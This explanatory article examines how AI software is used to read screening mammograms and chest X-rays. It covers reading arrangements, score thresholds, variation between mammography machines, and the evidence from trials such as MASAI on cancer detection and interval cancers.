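# AI reading of X-rays and mammograms: how radiologists review it and who sets the terms of use

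## What radiologists do and how AI tools read scans

Radiology uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays and CT scans, to find disease and guide treatment. A radiologist is a physician trained and licensed to interpret those images. For about a decade, companies have sold AI software that interprets them too. Langlotz (2025) reported in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* that radiology accounts for more than three-quarters of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. A radiologist usually still reads every image and signs the result. In 2026, however, the German company Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports some mammograms (X-rays of the breast) as normal without a radiologist reading them.

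### From the image to the report

Screening mammograms are for women without symptoms. The Dutch national programme invites women between 50 and 75 about every two years. At a screening centre, a technologist takes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side, for four images in all. A certified radiologist at a separate reading centre then goes through a batch of examinations, usually within a day or two, as *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* describes. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, put the reading rate of one Swedish hospital at 29 women an hour, or about two minutes each.

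The radiologist compares the images with the woman's earlier mammograms, if she has any, and recalls her for further tests if something looks suspicious. Otherwise, the woman waits for her next screening invitation. If she is among the few recalled, her family doctor refers her to a hospital breast unit, where staff examine her, take more images and, if doubt remains, take a tissue sample (a biopsy). Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations through these steps. Of the women recalled, about 39% had a biopsy and about one in five had cancer.

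When a radiologist reads an emergency chest X-ray, the patient is ill and another doctor is waiting for the result. The cause of the symptoms could be pneumonia, a collapsed lung, heart failure or something nobody has thought of yet. The image appears on the radiologist's worklist with a short request from the emergency doctor. The radiologist checks the patient's history and earlier images, examines the lungs, heart and bones, then dictates and signs a report of the findings and their likely meaning. A collapsed lung must be reported by phone straight away. At night, a trainee may write a preliminary report for a senior radiologist to confirm later. A tool that looks only for collapsed lungs covers a small part of what the emergency doctor wants to know, unlike a breast cancer tool in screening, which covers nearly the whole question.

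Radiologists also choose how a scan should be done, perform biopsies and other procedures, and advise colleagues. On-call radiologists take an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift, according to research cited in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*. Estimates of how much time radiologists spend reading scans vary widely. Langlotz estimated that they spend two-thirds of their time performing and interpreting imaging exams, but he averaged two small studies, one of which followed a single trainee. The other followed 14 radiologists in three Canadian hospitals, who spent only 36.4% of their time on interpretation, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported. In another study, covered by the news site AuntMinnie, 13 children's radiologists spent 52%. Predictions that AI would soon replace radiologists, which Isidro and Jha (2020)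 already described as hype, were based on the reading part of the job.

### One reader or two

A read is one reader's interpretation of one examination. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is double reading, in which two readers interpret each mammogram and a third person or a discussion settles disagreements. The two readers usually work independently, although in some programmes the second can look up the first reader's opinion.

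Screening programmes settle disagreements between readers in different ways. In Denmark, the most experienced screening radiologist decides, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. The British *Arbitration guidance* allows either a third reader or a small panel to decide. In the Dutch region that Coolen and colleagues studied, there was no arbitration, and one reader's suspicion was enough for a recall.

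In that Dutch arrangement, the first readers alone recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, which raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. Most of the extra cancers were small or at a very early stage, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledged that some might never have harmed the woman. They also could not rule out that radiologists read differently when they know a colleague will look too. Discussing doubtful cases can prevent the increase in recalls. Earlier studies cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found fewer recalls with double reading plus a consensus meeting or arbitration than with single reading.

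Double reading takes twice the reading time, and most of that time is spent on healthy women. This is why so many proposals for AI in screening start with the second read.

### How software turns an image into a score

Transpara, a well-documented mammography tool from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, uses convolutional neural networks. These programs pass small numerical filters over an image and combine the patterns they detect, layer by layer, into a number. The number is meaningless until developers train the network, which they do with past mammograms rather than written rules for what a cancer looks like. Each mammogram has a known outcome, either a cancer confirmed by biopsy or a normal result confirmed by later follow-up. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the true outcome and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error, until images that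 resemble past cancers get high numbers.

The result depends heavily on the training images, and outsiders know little about them. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that version 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them with biopsy-proven cancers, and that the details are proprietary. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, gives a figure of over a million for version 1.7.0. The figures might differ partly because one counts single images and the other counts whole examinations.

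One part of the software searches a new mammogram for calcifications (tiny specks of calcium), and another searches for masses and distortions in the soft tissue. The software marks calcifications on the image with diamonds and soft-tissue findings with outlines, according to *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*. It gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* that the software converts the highest region score in any of the four images into a risk score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination, using a table that the company keeps private.

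ScreenPoint calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. A 10 places an examination among the most suspicious tenth, but most women who get one do not have cancer. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, 1,223 of 15,356 examinations scored 10 and counted as positive, and 102 of those women, or one in twelve, had cancer. The software missed 13 of the 115 cancers found in the study. Eight of the 13 had a score of 9, so a slightly lower threshold (the score at which an examination is handled differently) would have caught them. Two had a score of 2, which is too low for any practical threshold to catch.

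Version 1.7.0 uses only the image, not the woman's age, risk factors or earlier mammograms. The score can also vary for no medical reason. Alström and colleagues repeatedly X-rayed an artificial breast containing a mass that radiologists judged highly suspicious. Five exposures at ordinary settings gave region scores from 33 to 56 in a newer version of the software, a spread wide enough to cross risk categories. The test used one artificial breast in a single view, so it is weak evidence about real patients.

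Hospitals choose how to use the score. Linköping University Hospital in Sweden assigns two radiologists to examinations that score 8 to 10, about 30% of the total, and one radiologist to the rest. Lyth and colleagues also modelled the option of assigning two radiologists only to examinations that score 10.

### What the tools do

The oldest tools, called computer-aided detection (CAD), have been on sale since the late 1990s and mark places for the radiologist to check without grading them. According to Vara, their recurring problem was too many false marks. Most current breast tools also assign a level of suspicion to each finding. Other tools prioritise scans, either by moving a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the worklist or by using a risk score to decide how many people read a mammogram. Both uses are called triage. Newer tools draft the written report, which a radiologist corrects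 and signs.

In autonomous reading, the software issues the result and no human reads the examination. Vara sells this function as "Autonomous Triage", a confusing name because triage ordinarily leaves at least one human reader. Whether a tool is autonomous depends partly on how the hospital uses it. A hospital could show the same risk score to radiologists as advice, use it to assign readers, or treat it as the final result, although regulators may have approved the tool for only one of these uses.

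How much work AI saves radiologists depends heavily on which tasks it does. Langlotz estimated the effects over five years, often using his own judgement where he found no measurements. He assumed that sorting the worklist would save 1% of interpretation time and that drafting reports would save 20%. Taking the radiologist out altogether could remove half the work of reading mammograms and 40% of the work of reading X-rays.

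### Ten thousand women

Judging any of these tools requires a few measures, and real figures make them easier to grasp. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, reported the outcomes of 1.84 million ordinary two-dimensional screening mammograms in the United States between 2011 and 2018. Scaled down to 10,000 women with one mammogram each, their counts look like this:

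| | Cancer diagnosed within a year | No cancer within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 53 | 975 | 1,028 |
| Passed as normal | 8 | 8,964 | 8,972 |
| Total | 61 | 9,939 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, is 53 of 61, or about 87%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test classifies as normal, is 8,964 of 9,939, or 90%. The recall rate is 1,028 in 10,000, or about 10%. The cancer detection rate, usually given per 1,000 women screened, is 5.3. Negative predictive value, the share of people with a normal result who do not have the disease, is 8,964 of 8,972, or 99.9%.

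The eight women in the bottom left had interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these tumours grow after the mammogram, while others were already visible on it. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer* cites research in which reviewers who knew the outcome found 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier images. The count also depends on the length of follow-up. Coolen and colleagues followed Dutch women for two years and found 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations, twice the American one-year figure. Their programme's sensitivity was 81%. Longer follow-up lowers this figure by giving more cancers time to surface, so it does not show that Dutch radiologists are worse readers.

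Most alarms are false because so few of the women have cancer. The radiologists wrongly recalled about one in ten of the 9,939 healthy women and found 53 cancers, so about 95% of recalls were false alarms. If specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity stayed the same, there would still be 99 false alarms for the 53 cancers found, and nearly two recalls in three would be false.

The same arithmetic makes almost every normal result correct, even if the mammograms are read badly. Someone who declared all 10,000 women normal without looking at the images would be right 99.4% of the time. If the number of missed cancers in the table doubled from 8 to 16, the negative predictive value would fall only from 99.91% to 99.82%. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a very high negative predictive value for software that misses many cancers. It is more useful to know how many of the 61 women with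 cancer are called normal.

Radiologists vary too, so "as good as a radiologist" is an imprecise standard. In the United States, experts consider a recall rate between 5% and 12% acceptable. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, updated in April 2026, only 71.5% of 165 radiologists fell within that range when reading tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

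### The decision

Screening programmes in Stockholm and Copenhagen have gone from two readers to one radiologist with access to AI, as Alström and colleagues report. The expert group behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests against this and in favour of two readers with AI support, but rates the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a separate group on AI in breast screening. In the meantime, anyone responsible for such a tool has to settle which examinations a radiologist must still read, what evidence would justify changing that, and who decides, since radiologists, hospitals, regulators and the people being screened may want different things.

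## Dividing the reading between the AI and the radiologist

A hospital that buys an AI mammography tool has to decide where in the reading to use it. That choice affects how much a human still sees, and therefore which mistakes people can notice.

### Radiologists read everything

In the simplest arrangement, the software's marks appear on the images while the radiologist reads them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, of which two, one in Spain and one in the United States, used this arrangement. In both, the decision was left to radiologists. A radiologist can dismiss a false mark and can also find a cancer that the software left unmarked, so a tumour goes unnoticed only if both miss it. However, a radiologist who sees no marks may search less carefully, which is a form of automation bias (following a machine's advice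 when one's own reading would have been right). The marks also may not save time. In an experiment described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, radiologists took about two and a half minutes per examination with or without them.

Hiding the software's opinion until the radiologists have decided protects their first judgement. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in Aberdeen in the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Two people read each mammogram as usual. The software's opinion was shown only if it favoured recall and the readers had decided against it, which happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. Two or three senior readers then looked again, mostly for less than half a minute. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. In four of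 those 11 cases, one of the original readers had been suspicious but was overruled at arbitration. The senior readers dismissed most of the other flags because earlier mammograms showed the same appearance. This arrangement adds reads instead of saving them, and it still misses any cancer that neither the original readers nor the software flag, or that the senior readers wrongly dismiss.

Software can also change the order of the worklist. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a simulation that compares reading chest X-rays in order of arrival with reading them in order of predicted urgency. The radiologist eventually reads every image, so a wrong score delays the diagnosis but doesn't prevent it. The delay can still be serious. If the software gives a collapsed lung a low priority, the patient waits behind people who are less ill, and nobody knows until the radiologist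 reaches the image. The order matters much less in breast screening, where readers work through batches over a day or two.

### One reader fewer

Software can replace the second reader of a mammogram. De Vries and colleagues modelled two versions of this arrangement. In one, a second human reads the mammogram only when the radiologist and the software disagree. In the more cautious version, a second human also reads it when both flag it as abnormal, so a second human always looks before a woman is recalled. In either version, if the radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, nobody else reads the mammogram, although a second radiologist might have found the cancer.

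Which reader the software replaces also matters. In the Danish programme that *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first, so replacing them loses more human skill.

When the radiologist and the software disagree about a mammogram, someone has to decide whether to recall the woman, or a rule has to settle it. One option is to recall every woman whom either flags, but in a German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, this could have raised recalls from 13% to as much as 25%. Another is to have humans settle the disagreements, which means more arbitration. In a simulation of the Western Australian programme, arbitration rose from about 5% of examinations to about 20%. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for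 breast cancer screening*, found a smaller increase with Google's software on past mammograms from five British screening services. Arbitration reads rose by 60%, but human reads before arbitration fell by 46% and total reading time fell by 32%.

Another approach is to have at least one radiologist read every mammogram and use the AI's score to decide which ones get a second reader. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists saw the software's marks only on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. They also recalled women in the top 1% of scores unless they saw an obvious false alarm. A single reader can still find a cancer with a low score, but there is no second reader to catch one that the first misses. The number of women with cancer who get only one reader depends on how well the software ranks cancers.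 Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, applied Vara's software to just over a million past Norwegian mammograms. About 93% of the cancers that screening had found were in the top tenth of scores. Under a rule like MASAI's, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms with the other 7%.

### Tags, warnings and drafts

Vara's usual product leaves the radiologists in place and is meant to direct their attention. In the worklist, it tags examinations as "normal" if it rates them as clearly unsuspicious. For the examinations it rates as most suspicious, it shows a warning and the location of the suspicious area only if the radiologist is about to pass the examination as normal. Vara calls this the safety net. The remaining examinations get neither a tag nor a warning.

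*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of this arrangement at 12 German screening sites. At least one radiologist used the software to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, and the warning appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of these women had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings concerned a real tumour.

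Mistaken "normal" tags are harder to catch. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, but they spent a median of only 16 seconds on each examination, against 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. If a hurried radiologist accepts a wrong tag, the safety net probably won't issue a warning, even though it uses a separate score. In the Norwegian data, 200 of the cancers found at screening were among the 80% of examinations that the software rated most normal, and none of the 200 reached even the top tenth of the safety-net score.

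AI-drafted reports raise a similar problem. Vara's software fills in the report for normal mammograms in advance, according to Grand Challenge's catalogue entry *Vara*, which relies on information from the company. Other tools draft reports on chest X-rays, which can contain dozens of possible findings. A radiologist can check a drafted sentence about a fracture against the image, but if the draft leaves the fracture out, the radiologist will find it only by reading the image independently of the draft.

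### No reader at all

In autonomous reading, the software reports the lowest-scoring examinations as normal and radiologists read the rest. Some proposals also let it recall the highest-scoring women directly. Further tests reveal a mistaken recall, but a mistaken normal result is discovered only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, which is two or three years later in most European programmes.

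Some of the missed cancers would not be subtle. If Vara's software had cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of mammograms in Norway, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening found. In 12 of those cases, both radiologists had independently rated the mammogram at least 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Hovda and colleagues acknowledged that the software should probably have scored these higher. The software would also have missed 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, but the radiologists had missed those too.

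### Counting the reads

Double reading takes 20,000 reads for 10,000 women. If two radiologists read the mammograms with the 1,000 highest AI scores and one reads the other 9,000, the total is 11,000 reads, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction in MASAI was 44%. Under Linköping's rule, two radiologists read the top 30% and one reads the rest, for a total of 13,000 reads. The table compares the same arrangements in a country that starts with single reading. It leaves out arbitration except where arbitration depends on the software.

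| Arrangement | Reads, starting from two readers | Reads, starting from one reader |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Marks, reordering, tags and warnings, or drafts | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| AI as the second reader | 10,000 plus disagreements | 10,000 plus disagreements |
| Two radiologists for the top 1,000 scores, one for the rest | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| AI alone clears the lowest 5,000 scores | 10,000 | 5,000 |
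| AI alone clears the lowest 7,000 scores | 6,000 | 3,000 |

A European programme can nearly halve its reads and still have a human read every mammogram, because it starts with two reads per examination, whereas the United States starts with one. An AI aid, however accurate, would still leave American radiologists with 10,000 reads per 10,000 examinations, and adopting the Swedish rule would increase that number. Only autonomous reading, in which AI clears some examinations without a radiologist, would reduce it. The country performs more than 38 million mammography examinations a year, according to *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, so clearing a tenth of them this way would remove nearly four million reads.

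The choice is therefore starker in the United States than in Europe. We can infer little about American hospitals from workload savings in Swedish or British trials, and anyone who expects AI to reduce the number of mammograms American radiologists read is in effect arguing for autonomous reading. Those who want a radiologist to read every image can still hope for better accuracy or faster reads, but the evidence on speed is weak. Sossavi and colleagues cite PRAIM for a 43% fall in reading time, from 67 to 39 seconds. But the 39 seconds is the average for examinations tagged normal and the 67 seconds the average for all the others, so the figures compare easy mammograms with harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure how long radiologists took without the software.

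Reducing the number of reads frees less time than the percentages suggest, even in Europe. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of the working time of Norway's breast radiologists. Halving the reads would save 4.5% of their time, or a little over three full-time posts nationally. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to just under 5%, the extra recalls would use up the whole saving.

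Arbitration can also use up the time saved on reading. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 women went to arbitration instead of 500, as in the Western Australian simulation, and that each case went to a Norwegian consensus meeting. Using the Norwegian estimates of one minute per read and five minutes per case for two or three radiologists, replacing the second reader with AI would increase the work from about 440 hours to about 580. The five-minute estimate is deliberately generous. At the roughly two minutes that Norwegian centres recorded, the extra arbitration work would roughly cancel out the time saved on reading.

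### Choosing a threshold

Every arrangement that relies on a score needs a threshold, and the effects of that threshold are easiest to see when the software clears examinations without a radiologist. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this with 114,229 American screening mammograms and Mirai, a free model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year. A radiologist had already read each mammogram, so the researchers could check which of the cleared women the radiologist had recalled and which had cancer.

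The table scales their counts to 10,000 women, 76 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Its figures are calculated as if radiologists read the remaining mammograms as before. The last column shows the additional reads saved for every additional cancer missed, compared with the row above.

| Clear scores up to | Reads | Recalls | Cancers missed | Reads saved per additional missed cancer |
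|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 10,000 | 866 | 13.0 | |
| 0.02 | 9,012 | 814 | 13.1 | 5,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 649 | 15.6 | 1,070 |
| 0.10 | 4,404 | 500 | 19.5 | 510 |
| 0.20 | 2,540 | 346 | 25.3 | 320 |

Saving the first thousand reads adds almost no missed cancers, although that estimate rests on only two additional misses in the whole dataset. After that, the number of cancers missed per read saved rises quickly. Someone who stops at 0.02 treats almost any avoidable miss as unacceptable and gives up most of the possible saving. Moving from 0.10 to 0.20 saves 320 reads for each additional missed cancer, or a little over five hours of work at the Norwegian pace. It also spares about 26 healthy women a recall and the worry and tests that follow. A hospital with a long backlog might accept that trade-off, even though a woman whose cancer the software missed probably would not.

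At 0.05, the software would miss 2.6 more cancers per 10,000 women than the radiologists did. Bernstein and colleagues point out that radiologists might read better if they had fewer normal mammograms to review. If they found 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed among the remaining examinations, the total number of missed cancers would not rise. The 30% is hypothetical, and even if it were right, choosing 0.05 on these grounds would mean accepting that finding an extra cancer in one woman makes up for missing one in another.

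Choosing a threshold by formula still involves a value judgement. The researchers describe the 0.20 threshold as "mathematically optimal" because it maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. This dataset had 131 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so wrongly clearing one woman with cancer counts as no worse than having a radiologist read 131 normal mammograms, which takes about two hours. (The last column of the table gives a higher figure because it averages over a whole step and ignores cancers that the radiologist also missed.) Few people would choose that trade-off if asked directly. Bernstein and colleagues recommend no particular threshold and leave the choice to policy, based on staffing, legal context and patients' preferences.

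The stakes are lower if the threshold only decides who gets a second reader. Narrowing Linköping's rule from the top 30% to the top 10% would save 2,000 second reads per 10,000 women, and every woman would still have a first reader.

### Why a threshold may not transfer

The figures in the table are for Mirai at one American health system, where clearing 56% of examinations would have missed about 10% of the cancers that radiologists had found. In Norway, clearing 50% with Vara's software would have missed 0.4%. The two models can't be compared fairly because the countries, follow-up and purposes differ, but the results show that the share of examinations cleared is a poor guide to safety.

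A threshold that works on one scanner can fail on another, even in the same programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran one commercial tool, ProFound AI, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The median score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines. Differences between the women did not explain the gap. With a single threshold of 23, the software flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations but only 5% of the Philips ones. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines, but only 2 of 62 on the Siemens machines. If a hospital used that threshold to assign second readers, a woman's chance of getting one would depend heavily on which machine took her mammogram.

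The likely reason is that the software learns from finished images, and manufacturers process the raw signal in different ways. An executive at iCAD, which makes the tool, told the researchers that most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Hospitals also configure the same equipment differently. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses varied across 498 British systems.

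Separate thresholds for each manufacturer's machines helped only partly in Switzerland. The best values, 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips, cut the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7%. But the software still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on Philips machines, and the number it missed on Siemens machines rose from 2 to 4. Blum and colleagues concluded that some machines may be unsuitable for the tool at any threshold.

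Thresholds also become outdated. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using British mammograms from about 2016, then ran the software silently in two London screening services in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%. In Aberdeen, the manufacturer recommended recalibrating before GEMINI began, but de Vries and colleagues had neither the time nor the approvals, so they used thresholds from older local data.

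The effect of a threshold also depends on the women being screened. If cancer is twice as common in one population as in another, the same threshold will clear roughly twice as many cancers among the same number of women, even if the software is equally accurate in both. The mix of new and returning women can also change the result. In the older British data, the software recalled fewer women than the first human reader at first screenings (7.1% against 11.8%), but more than the human readers at later screenings.

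A hospital could set its own threshold for each machine, but to do so reliably it would need enough cancers among that machine's mammograms. In two years of Swiss screening, the 5,136 mammograms taken on GE machines yielded 20 screen-detected cancers.

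## What trials of AI in mammography screening found

A hospital may decide how to use the software and what threshold to set without knowing whether its patients will be better off. To find out, researchers have to compare women screened with and without the software. American radiologists adopted an earlier generation of software before anyone had made that comparison on a large scale.

### The first generation of software

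The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. Early studies suggested that it might help radiologists miss fewer cancers, according to *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and its use later became almost universal.

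Later, large studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) had poor results. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 American centres, seven of which had started using CAD. There, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear gain in sensitivity. The seven centres found 34% more in situ cancers, which are still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began, but this increase could have been due to chance. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, point out that the centres did not find more invasive cancers.

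*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with newer equipment and 625,625 mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. By then, Medicare had been paying for CAD for more than a decade.

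CAD made so many false marks that radiologists got used to dismissing them and could easily dismiss a correct one. Testing the software alone could not have revealed this, because it depended on how radiologists responded to the marks. Wide use didn't show that CAD helped either, because Medicare paid for it regardless. Today's software is more accurate, but good standalone results and a long list of customers are still weak reasons to buy it.

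### How MASAI worked

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides the best evidence on the newer tools. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. Only 172 women declined to take part, so the participants were very close to the ordinary screening population. A computer assigned each woman to a group after the technologist had taken her images, and neither she nor the technologist knew which group she was in. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, the women in them should have been alike, so any difference in results too large for chance must come from how the radiologists read the mammograms.

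In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first's opinion. In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 scored each examination first, and only the 7.2% that scored 10 got a second reader. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but were told to read the images before switching on the software's marks. Sixteen radiologists did all the reading at one unit in Malmö. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

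Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the AI scores because they expected a high score to make a radiologist more willing to recall a woman and a low score to make a false alarm less likely. MASAI therefore tested triage, scores and marks together, and its results can't show how much each contributed.

The plan included a safety check after 80,000 women, because single reading might have led radiologists to miss more cancers. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the detection rate in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

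### More cancers found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the detection results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women screened. That is 29% more, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 9% to 51%. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group. There were 772 false alarms in the AI group and 765 in the control group, so almost all the additional recalls were of women with cancer.

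The AI group needed 61,248 reads and the control group 109,692, counting those at consensus meetings. Some of the researchers had feared that radiologists reading alone would refer more cases to these meetings, but the share was nearly the same in both groups (3.8% against 3.7%). Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated that at 50 examinations an hour, the reduction in reads among the first 80,000 women equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

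The gain in detection was 20% at the safety check and 29% in the final results, so most of the increase must have come from the women who joined after the check. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.6 in the control group for those last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and trusted it more. That is possible, but these rates are based on only 94 and 59 cancers, and counts this small can vary a lot by chance.

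Finding more cancers is useful only if finding them early helps. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis. The woman then has unnecessary surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy. No test can tell whether an individual woman's tumour is overdiagnosed, so researchers look at which kinds of cancer account for the increase in detection.

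In MASAI, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues stress that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, than the control group, and that about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. These results are encouraging, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing grade, and only six were grade III. The number of tumours larger than two centimetres was about the same in both groups. The software seems to have helped radiologists find some dangerous cancers earlier, along with slow-growing ones whose discovery may not have mattered.

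### Fewer interval cancers?

A good way to tell these apart is to count interval cancers, which are those diagnosed later, between screenings. If the additional cancers would soon have caused symptoms, the AI group should have fewer interval cancers. Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported them after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The counts below combine these results, as published by ecancer in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), with the earlier ones.

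| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group.

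The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, although that figure made the headlines. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* is typical, and ecancer also reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The difference was 11 women out of more than 100,000, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For every 100,000 women screened, the best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers, but the figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* are compatible with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

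MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The worst plausible result was 18% more, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. This rules out a large harm, but the result is still compatible with a small harm, no effect or a benefit. Gommers and colleagues acknowledged that the trial "was not powered to show superiority", as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a European expert panel also called the reduction nonsignificant. At these interval cancer rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

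The reported falls in particular kinds of interval cancer are also uncertain. The AI group had 43 invasive interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 27% fewer than the control group's 59. The same kind of calculation gives a range from about half as many as in the control group to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues presented these counts as descriptive, but ecancer presented fewer aggressive and advanced cancers as a finding in its headline.

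The 20% margin is also a value judgement, which Lång and colleagues made by weighing interval cancers against the reading work saved. At the control group's rate, 20% is about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. A programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably refuse that risk, while one that can't staff double reading might accept it.

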